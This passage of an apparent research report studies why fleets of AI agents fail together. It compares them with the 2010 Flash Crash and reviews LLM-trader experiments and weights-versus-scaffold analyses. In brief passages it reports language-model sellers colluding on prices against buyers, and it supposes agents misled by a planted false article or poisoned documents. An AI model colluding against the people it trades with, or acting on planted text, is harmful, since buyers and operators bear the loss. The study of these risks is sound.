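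The E-mini fell by more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28, when the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Its price then began to recover, but trading in individual shares was disrupted. The sudden fall triggered automatic pauses in many firms' own programs at about the same time. Some firms then withdrew from the market, leaving few buyers. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000.

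These pauses resemble safety classifiers that fail closed. The firms had set them up separately, using different combinations of market signals, and each pause protected the firm that used it. The regulators concluded that the market can cope when one participant withdraws, but a crisis can develop when many withdraw at once.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, disputed how much the large order mattered. It pointed out that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and made more than half of its sales while prices were rising. This fits the regulators' figures, which show that the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much the order influenced other traders.

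In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the previous three days. High-frequency traders' holdings responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as before it, so their programs apparently did not malfunction. But these traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, far too few to absorb an order to sell 75,000.

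The CFTC later accused another trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders he intended to cancel. His program allegedly put close to $200 million of selling pressure on the E-mini for over two hours before the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, according to the CFTC. But farmdoc daily, a University of Illinois publication, argues that his orders usually moved prices too little to have caused the crash. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit.

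### Signals, positions and reactions

Automated traders can fail together because they read the same signal, hold similar positions or react to one another's trades. Each of these causes has some counterpart outside finance.

| Mechanism | Example in markets | Counterpart among other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Same signal | A sudden price fall triggers many firms' pauses | Agents read the same wrong document or tool result |
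| Similar positions | One fund's sale reduces the value of other funds' shares | Agents rely on the same limited capacity, such as one backup provider |
| Reactions to trades | Fast trading raises volume, and a program sells more | Agents copy one another's messages, or overload a service with retries |

The first mechanism, a common cause, is the one most likely to matter outside finance, because agents that never interact can still read the same web page. Sarao tried to exploit this mechanism with his orders, much as someone might plant a false article for search agents to find.

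The second mechanism operates only when agents rely on the same scarce resource, such as a backup provider's spare capacity. Like the funds in 2007, an operator may not know how many others are relying on that capacity. If they share no such resource, two coding agents at different companies can make the same mistake without making each other's work harder.

The third is a form of contagion. Retries during an outage work like the forced-sale loop, and the OpenAI agents on the unsanctioned message board reacted to one another more directly.

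### Experiments with language-model traders

Research on whether language models make markets less stable has produced mixed results. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested four models for herding, which they define as ignoring private information to follow the market. They repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and traders receive a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Traders also see the price and earlier trades, then decide what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one.

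The models acted on their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models never herded, but the professionals did so in only about 5% to 6% of decisions, so there was little herding to eliminate.

The models' independence was partly a mistake. In one case the price was 62, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. Earlier trades suggested that other traders had good news. Taking those trades into account would have given values of 96 and 83, so the best choice was to buy after either signal. The models herded in 47% of decisions when Hansen and Lee (2026) gave them extra guidance on maximising profit. A shared system prompt could therefore make a whole fleet of trading agents start following the market.

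Less herding does not necessarily reduce correlation. Suppose two agents always follow their signals, and each signal is right 70% of the time. If the signals are independent, both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so the agents make the same trade 58% of the time. If both agents use the same news report as their signal, they make the same trade every time, although neither is copying the other. Hansen and Lee gave traders separate signals and deliberately set aside the risk of many firms using similar models.

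Two experiments in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) also suggest that this risk is real. In one, shared prompts made trading agents' actions more alike. In the other, agents that read the same misleading commentary mispriced an asset together, and more capable models behaved more alike.

Such similarity can help or harm a market, depending on whether the agents are right. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market with a market maker, language-model traders and noise traders. As language models replaced the noise traders, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value for all three model families tested. Some families corrected the price better than others, mainly because they traded more aggressively when the price seemed wrong. The same aggressiveness could push the price away from its true value if the traders all relied on a false report.

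Markets can be unstable even when the agents in them run on different models. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 language models and found that markets with a mixture of them could swing widely without any outside shock. Agents that raised their own profits could also make prices more volatile. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that in double auctions, where both buyers and sellers name prices, prices settled towards the competitive level less well than in markets of people.

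Some trading agents also collude. Hansen and Lee cite work by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which programs that learned by trial and error coordinated their trades to earn more than competition would allow. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) put five buyers and five sellers, all language models, in a market for 30 rounds. Sellers running on different models were not always less prone to collude than sellers sharing one model. The choice of model still mattered, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers were more willing than GPT-4.1 sellers to compromise with buyers. Sellers that collude may be doing what their owners want, but they harm the buyers.

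### Language models in live markets

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes two fleets of trading agents working outside the laboratory. In February and March 2026, 3,505 agents on one Qwen model traded users' real cryptocurrency for 21 days. They called the model 7.5 million times, or about once every 14 minutes per agent. From June to August, a second fleet traded on live prices, mostly with simulated accounts of $10,000. Neither fleet could reliably predict which way prices would move, and the second lost money and did worse than ordinary retail traders.

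These results are not evidence of correlated failure, because a fleet can lose money on average without its members losing at the same time. Measuring correlation would require comparing the agents' trades minute by minute, allowing for the different instructions their users gave them. Most agents in the second fleet made simulated trades, so they couldn't affect one another through market prices.

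Professional investment systems can depend on a common signal even when they use many methods. *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes 44 agents that choose investments for an institution. Twenty-one of them build portfolios in different ways, and one of these tries to differ from the rest. But a single agent first judges the state of the economy, and the agents that forecast returns for each type of investment all use its judgment. If it mistakes the start of a recession for an expansion, the error could affect all 21 portfolios, although methods that don't use return forecasts would be less exposed.

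### Regulators' concerns

Hansen and Lee cite three reports from financial authorities on how AI could make trading more correlated. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that widespread use of AI could lead firms to adopt similar models and so make markets more correlated. *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2025), by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raises a related concern about market concentration. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2024) lists herding among the most often cited risks of generative AI in capital markets.

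Hansen and Lee's experiment provides some reassurance about herding but very little about common models or concentrated suppliers. The reports also concern future risks. Hansen and Lee note that it is too early in AI adoption to see its effects on whole markets. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes simultaneous selling by agents that use similar models as a plausible risk.

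### Limits of the comparison

Traders affect one another through prices, but most agents have no such link. On 6 May 2010, traders who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares spread the fall in prices from the futures market to the stock market within minutes. If a refund agent pays the wrong customer, that doesn't lead another shop's agent to make the same mistake. Market crashes are therefore a poor guide to how fast failures spread through most fleets, although they may be a better guide for agents that set prices, bid for advertising or compete for scarce computing capacity.

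Markets also have ways to stop and repair a failure. A fall in prices attracts buyers who profit by correcting it, which helps explain why shares recovered within a day in 2007 and within about 20 minutes in 2010. After the 2010 crash, the exchanges cancelled the 20,000 most extreme trades, and regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any covered share whose price moves by 10% within five minutes. Agents outside finance have no common exchange that could pause all of them or cancel their actions, and some actions, such as deleting a database, may be impossible to reverse. A provider can halt agents that use its own models, but agents that use other models will keep running.

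Developers of trading agents may leave out the controls that market rules require. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* rated academic designs for language-model traders and found that none of them implemented these controls.

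## How much each shared layer contributes compared with the weights

Researchers have compared the scaffold with the weights more often than any other layer, and the results conflict. An analysis of nine benchmarks suggests that sharing a scaffold probably does more than sharing a model to make agents fail on the same tasks, but counts from a large coding test suggest the opposite. For most other layers, incidents show how far a fault can spread, but no experiment has compared the layer's effect with that of shared weights.

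### Which differences make agents fail together

Suppose several agents attempt the same set of tasks. Let p(t, m, s) be the chance that model m fails task t under scaffold s. This chance splits into parts:

p(t, m, s) = average + T + M + S + TM + TS + MS + TMS

T is how much harder the task is than average for every agent. M and S are how much worse than average the model and the scaffold are overall. TM is any extra trouble the model has with this task, and TS is any extra trouble the scaffold causes on it. MS is how badly the model and scaffold suit each other across all tasks, and TMS is what remains after the other terms are accounted for.

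If the parts are unrelated to one another, the covariance between two agents' failures across tasks depends on what the agents share:

| Shared by the two agents | Covariance across tasks |
|---|---|
| Neither model nor scaffold | Var(T) |
| Scaffold only | Var(T) + Var(TS) |
| Model only | Var(T) + Var(TM) |
| Both | Var(T) + Var(TS) + Var(TM) + Var(TMS) |

The table omits M, S and MS because they are the same on every task. They change how often an agent fails, but not which tasks it fails. Comparing the scaffold with the weights therefore means comparing Var(TS) with Var(TM).

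A shared layer's contribution to correlated failure depends on which tasks agents fail together, which average scores don't show. Suppose every agent on scaffold A fails tasks 1 to 20 out of 100, and every agent on scaffold B fails tasks 21 to 40. Both scaffolds average 80%, so comparing averages would suggest that the scaffold makes no difference. Yet agents on the same scaffold fail exactly the same tasks, and agents on different scaffolds never fail the same task. Conversely, if scaffold C makes every agent fail an extra 20% of tasks at random, its average score drops sharply, but the extra failures coincide only by chance.

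### Task-specific effects across nine benchmarks

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates task-specific variation across both scaffolds and models. A pooled analysis of nine of its 22 benchmarks, with 29,923 runs, 54 models and 13 scaffolds, gives an 84% probability that the variation across scaffolds is larger. Two agents that share only a scaffold therefore probably fail on the same tasks more often than two agents that share only a model.

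The same analysis found no evidence that overall ability varies more across scaffolds than across models, or the reverse. A scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves without changing its average performance.

The 84% is the probability that the scaffold term is larger, not a measure of how much larger it is. Each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. Eight included the same general-purpose scaffold, usually alongside one built for that benchmark. Scaffolds that different may overlap less in the tasks they fail than two competing products would.

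The definition of a model may also have made the scaffold's contribution look larger relative to that of the weights. Hardy and colleagues counted GPT-5 at high and at minimal reasoning effort as two models, although both have the same weights. If such variants fail on the same tasks, the analysis can attribute part of the effect of their shared weights to general task difficulty.

How much the scaffold mattered varied widely between benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues measured how similarly two scaffolds rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. They estimated 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, a scientific programming test, but only 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58.

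### What the SWE-Bench Pro V2 counts imply

The coding comparison by Dan and colleagues, described earlier, seems to give the opposite answer, but its figures for model and scaffold measure only differences in average scores. Across nine combinations of model and scaffold, the task explained 31.7% of the variance in success, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29%, and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.36%. Each system (a model in a particular scaffold) attempted each task only once, so the remaining 65% mixes chance with the interactions between task and model, between task and scaffold, and among all three.

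The published counts show how many tasks each model solved under one scaffold but not another. Inkling, for example, failed 65 tasks under mini-swe-agent and 54 under OpenCode, including 31 that it failed under both. If the failures were independent, it would have failed only about 5 under both. Across the nine pairs that share a model but not a scaffold, the average correlation between failures is about 0.40, weighted toward pairs with more failures.

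The task's 31.7% share makes it possible to estimate the correlation for the other pairs too. If nine systems attempt a task, the variance of their average result across tasks is:

(sum of the 9 variances + 2 × sum of the 36 covariances) / 81

Dividing this by the total variance gives the task's share, so the published 31.7% determines the sum of the covariances. Subtracting the covariances of the nine same-model pairs leaves those of the 27 pairs with different models, whose average correlation is about 0.22. Pairs that share a model were therefore clearly more correlated in this test.

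Nine of those 27 pairs share a scaffold, and the counts don't show how much these nine contribute to the average of 0.22. If sharing a scaffold adds nothing, the nine and the other 18 both average 0.22, and sharing a model adds 0.18. For the scaffold to matter as much as the model, the nine would have to average about 0.40 and the other 18 about 0.13. This is possible, but it would mean sharing a scaffold triples the correlation.

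These estimates depend heavily on Inkling, which failed between 54 and 102 tasks under each scaffold, compared with 15 to 26 for Kimi K3. The three scaffolds were all general coding tools, so they may have been more alike than those in Hardy and colleagues' analysis, which could explain why the two results conflict.

### Why comparisons of average scores disagree

Other researchers have compared the effects of models and scaffolds on average scores, which don't measure joint failure. Their results show how much the comparison depends on which models, scaffolds and tasks a study includes.

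In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open-weight models under five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. They averaged the scores over tasks before splitting the variance, which removed the task-specific terms. The model accounted for 57.5% of the variance, the scaffold for 12.4%, their interaction for 11.9% and differences between repeated runs for 18.2%. The scaffold's share was 25.4% on questions about long patient histories and 5.3% on clinical calculations.

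*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested ten models under seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, once each. For nine of the models, scores under the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. For Qwen3.8-27B, they differed by 39.2 points because it did very badly under two scaffolds, Goose and Nanobot. In the Goose runs that the researchers inspected, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that did not exist, and 68 of these were attempts to read a file. Goose has no tool for reading text files, so other models read them through its command line.

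*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under three scaffolds on 89 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the 21 model-scaffold combinations ranged from 19% to 45%.

To make all four studies comparable, the next table splits only the variation between systems' average scores. The figures for the coding, general work and command-line studies are calculated from the published results.

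| Tasks | Models × scaffolds | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 × 3 | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Medical | 5 × 5 | 58% | 12% | 30% |
| General work | 10 × 7 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| General work, without Qwen | 9 × 7 | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Command line | 7 × 3 | 34% | 27% | 40% |

Most of the interaction between model and scaffold in the general work study came from one model's trouble with two scaffolds. Removing that model raises the share attributed to model choice from 51% to 71% and more than halves the interaction. A company that ran all ten models under Goose would have seen its Qwen agents fail far more often than the rest, even though all its agents used the same scaffold.

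The command-line result also overstates the model's share relative to the scaffold's. Random variation in pass rates adds more to the model's share because the study compared seven models but only three scaffolds. If the whole 40% attributed to interaction and noise is chance, subtracting the expected effect of chance leaves about 20% for the scaffold and 14% for the model. However, a single pass rate based on about 85 tasks has a standard error of around 5 percentage points, so it remains uncertain which of the two contributes more.

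How much the scaffold appears to matter also depends on which models a study compares. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that scaffolds often matter more than models when the models are about equally capable and the tasks are long. It notes that six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another on SWE-bench Pro under the same scaffold, while changing the scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. Many of the paper's other examples come from published reports of large improvements, which may not be typical.

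The medical study shows the same effect within a single dataset. On questions about long patient histories, changing the scaffold produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model. When the researchers left out two of the five models, the ratio rose to 1.45. They also cite a ratio of 7.8 from a coding test by Zhang and colleagues, which used three frontier models.

### Why the pass rates don't show joint failures

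Even a precise split of the 21 pass rates would not show which systems fail on the same tasks. Kimi K2, for example, passed 33% of the 89 command-line tasks under MiniSWE and 33% under Terminus2, so it failed about 60 under each. The number it failed under both could be anywhere from 31 to 60. Calculating the correlation requires each system's result on each task.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the same broad type of error was the most common in all 21 systems, causing 44% to 80% of each system's failures. In these errors, the agent had the information it needed but ignored or misread it, or acted without checking. But two agents can both make this type of error and still fail different tasks.

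The study also left out some failures that shared layers are likely to cause. Of 5,040 possible runs, 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished, mostly because of problems with the infrastructure or the test software. The researchers reasonably excluded these runs because they wanted to study the agents' behaviour, but this would also remove failures caused by a provider outage or a crashing scaffold.

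Yao and colleagues describe a failure that depended more on the model than on the scaffold. In an expense review task, 21 of the 70 systems left out an exception that applied to a missing receipt. Four of the ten models included it under every scaffold, but under every scaffold at least one model left it out. An operator could have avoided this mistake by choosing one of those four models, but not by changing the scaffold alone. This is a single task, so it doesn't show how common such failures are.

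### Removing part of a scaffold under two models

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a real scaffold fault. They built a simple scaffold with parts they could switch off and tested it with Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-OSS-120B on 24 browser tasks, such as resolving a denied insurance claim. The table shows the results.

| Part removed | Change for Qwen | Change for GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
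| None (starting success rate) | 44% | 18% |
| Shortening of old history | −39 points | −17 points |
| Written plan | No change | −18 points |
| Direct access to tools | No change | −15 points |

Qwen and GPT-OSS both almost always failed when they had no way to shorten their history. Their contexts exceeded the limit in 67 of 72 Qwen runs and 48 of 65 GPT-OSS runs. An operator that used each model as a backup for the other would have lost nearly all its successful runs at once.

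The other two changes hurt only GPT-OSS on these tasks. Without a written plan, it stopped much earlier, and its median number of turns fell from 176.5 to 63. Without direct access to tools, an agent had to search for a tool and then call it through a separate command. Both models often found the right tool but tried to call it directly, which the scaffold rejected. Qwen, however, still completed as many browser tasks as before.

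The results for old history probably overstate how often a fault in shortening it would matter, because the researchers set a low context limit so that the scaffold would have to shorten the history. Under the models' normal limits, the commercial and open-source scaffolds in the main study shortened it in only 2% to 5% of runs. Such a fault would therefore not have affected most runs in that study, but it could still have stopped nearly all the longest tasks.

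In the main study's clinical calculations and questions about patient histories, the choice of scaffold usually affected whether the agent gave an answer more than whether its answer was right. Among questions that agents answered under every scaffold, average scores differed across scaffolds by only 0.02 to 0.06 in eight of the ten combinations of model and task type. The share of runs with an answer differed by as much as 54 percentage points. Operators can detect missing answers more easily than wrong ones, so some scaffold failures may be easier to catch than failures caused by the weights.

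### Shared kinds of mistake

In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared agents' mistakes rather than their scores. They turned 14 benchmark tasks into 347 new test environments and ran 22 combinations of model and scaffold. A language model then grouped the 1,244 resulting failures by cause. In one group, agents on three models kept planning a required tool call but never made it.

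Of the 190 pairs of systems compared, nine were closely related. Three of these pairs used different versions of a model under the same scaffold, and six used Claude Sonnet 5 under different scaffolds. Four of the nine (44%) shared at least one group of failures, compared with 26 of the other 181 pairs (14%).

This is very weak evidence for ranking the layers. One more match among the nine pairs would have raised the 44% to 56%. The six Sonnet pairs also overlap, because they come from only four scaffolds. And the 44% combines both kinds of pair, so it can't show whether sharing a scaffold or sharing a model matters more.

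Of the 20 systems that had any failures, 15 used the same scaffold, Terminus 2, so 102 of the 181 pairs in the comparison group also shared a scaffold. Even if all 26 matches came from these pairs, only about a quarter of them would have had a kind of failure in common. In this sample, sharing a scaffold did not usually make unrelated models produce the same kind of recorded failure.

But the search adapted to each system, so the systems faced different tasks. Systems with more recorded failures also had more chances to match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 under Terminus 2 had 143 recorded failures, while GLM-5.2 had 11. Agents that make the same kind of mistake may also make it on different tasks or at different times.

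### Faults that come and go

All of these experiments compare agents on the same tasks while the models and scaffolds stay fixed. This works well for studying a panel of agents that votes on one decision, but in many fleets each agent has its own work. If two agents work on unrelated tasks, neither task difficulty nor a weakness in their shared weights makes them fail together, unless something gives both of them tasks that trigger the weakness.

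An outage or a faulty update can affect agents whatever their tasks are. If a cause is active for a share q of the time and raises every agent's failure rate by d while it lasts, the covariance identity from the first section gives an added covariance of:

q × (1 − q) × d²

The table applies this to four cases. The outage is active 0.5% of the time, matching the Claude API's reported downtime in September 2026. The prompt error is based on the line Anthropic added to Claude Code for about four days in April, counted here over 90 days. The other two cases are invented.

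| Cause | Time active | Rise in failure rate | Average extra failures | Added covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider outage | 0.5% | 100 points | 0.5% | 0.0050 |
| Small prompt error | 4.4% | 3 points | 0.13% | 0.00004 |
| Flaw in the weights, triggered by 1% of tasks at random | Always | 1 point | 1% | 0 |
| Same flaw, triggered for every agent on 1% of days | 1% | 100 points | 1% | 0.0099 |

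The outage adds about 130 times as much covariance as the prompt error, although it causes only about four times as many failures. Covariance depends on the square of the rise in failure rates, so it gives more weight to rare events that stop every agent. This makes it a useful measure for an operator worried about the worst day. If the concern is the total number of bad refunds, the average failure rate and how long each fault goes unnoticed are more useful.

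The flaw in the weights causes the same number of failures in both cases, but the failures are correlated only when the trigger reaches every agent on the same day. A new type of fraud or a change in invoice format could be such a trigger. The share of correlated failure that comes from the weights therefore depends partly on how similar the agents' tasks are and when they arrive.

### Comparing the layers

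No single measurement can rank all the layers, but the evidence in the earlier sections supports a rough comparison. The next table grades the strength of that evidence, not the size of the risk. Evidence is "strong" if researchers or companies have directly observed many agents failing together and identified the shared component, "moderate" if they have confirmed the effects of a fault but inferred how many agents fail together, and "weak" if most of the argument is inference.

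| Layer | Who a fault can reach | How it starts | Visibility | Typical harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every copy of the model | When a task triggers the flaw | Often low | The same wrong answer or action | Strong |
| Scaffold and system prompt | Users of one version, on any model that the fault affects | Within minutes on a server, or as users update | High for crashes, low for small declines | Unfinished or poorer work | Moderate |
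| Defaults and permissions | Everyone who keeps the setting | After an update, or when another fault occurs | Low until something goes wrong | Larger damage from an error | Moderate |
| Tools and packages | Everyone who calls the tool or installs the release | At once for a service, over hours for a package | High for errors, low for false results | Wrong actions, stolen passwords | Moderate |
| Documents and memory | Everyone who reads the false text | When agents next retrieve it | Low | The same wrong answer on any model | Moderate |
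| Provider outage | Everyone who uses the provider or its failed supplier | Within minutes | High | Delays and half-finished tasks | Strong |
| Unannounced model change | Some or all requests to one host | At once or in stages | Low | A lasting drop in quality | Moderate |
| Safety classifier | Everyone under the same policy | Within minutes of a change | High for blocked work, low for missed harm | Stopped work or lost protection | Moderate |
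| Fine-tuning data | Several models, including competitors' | Over months, as developers train | Low | A similar flaw under a similar trigger | Weak |

The strong grade for shared weights applies to agents working on the same task, where researchers have measured more joint failure in same-model pairs than in mixed pairs. The strong grade for provider outages applies to agents that use the same provider. The evidence that separate providers fail together is much weaker, and nobody has confirmed a common cause for all three of the September 2026 outages.

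Documents are the only other layer whose effect researchers have compared fairly directly with the model's. In the simulated votes and the small test of payment monitors described earlier, wrong approvals depended more on the source than on the model. Both covered cases where the source was wrong, and neither shows how often that happens in practice.

The evidence is weakest for shared fine-tuning data, but it could still matter a great deal. Any flaw it gives to all the models in a study counts towards T, so comparing the weights with the other layers can make the data look unimportant.

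### An experiment that could rank them

To compare the weights with the scaffold, researchers could run every model under every scaffold on the same tasks and calculate the average covariance for each kind of pair. Subtraction then gives the two quantities that matter:

Var(TM) = covariance for pairs sharing only a model − covariance for pairs sharing neither

Var(TS) = covariance for pairs sharing only a scaffold − covariance for pairs sharing neither

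One run per task is enough for both, because each pair consists of two different systems. Repeated runs are needed only to measure how often two copies with the same model and scaffold fail together. The models should be about equally capable, and the tasks should be neither too easy nor too hard. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the best system failed only four tasks, which leaves almost no failures to compare.

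A study that ran every combination of six models, six scaffolds and 300 tasks three times would need 32,400 runs. At about $0.25 per run, the average in the general work study, it would cost around $8,000. At the $2.30 to $3 per task that Dan and colleagues report for several frontier systems, it would cost between $75,000 and $97,000.

Adding scaffolds would probably be more useful than adding tasks. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of their model rankings by at most 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, because the benchmarks had so few scaffolds. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. These figures are for model rankings, but estimates of joint failure have the same problem, because three scaffolds are too few to represent all scaffolds, however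 many tasks are used.

Existing data could give a first estimate of how much a shared scaffold contributes to correlated failure compared with a shared model. Yao and colleagues plan to release all their runs. Their 70 systems form 315 pairs that share only a scaffold, 210 that share only a model and 1,890 that share neither. The medical study has fewer tasks but repeated each run three times, so its data could also show how often agents that share both fail together.

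Measuring how much the other layers contribute requires deliberately introducing faults into them. Researchers could give each agent one of two versions of every component, such as two document collections, two copies of a payment tool and two safety classifiers. They could then introduce an error into one version at a time and measure how much more often the exposed agents fail. This would give d in the formula above for each kind of fault, on the same tasks and scale as the effect of the weights. They would have to count crashes and unfinished runs as failures instead of excluding them.

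This kind of experiment can't measure how often real faults occur, which is the other number in the formula. That rate has to come from incident records kept by providers, toolmakers and deployers. Public records are fairly good for outages but much poorer for false tool results and stale documents, which may leave no error to report.
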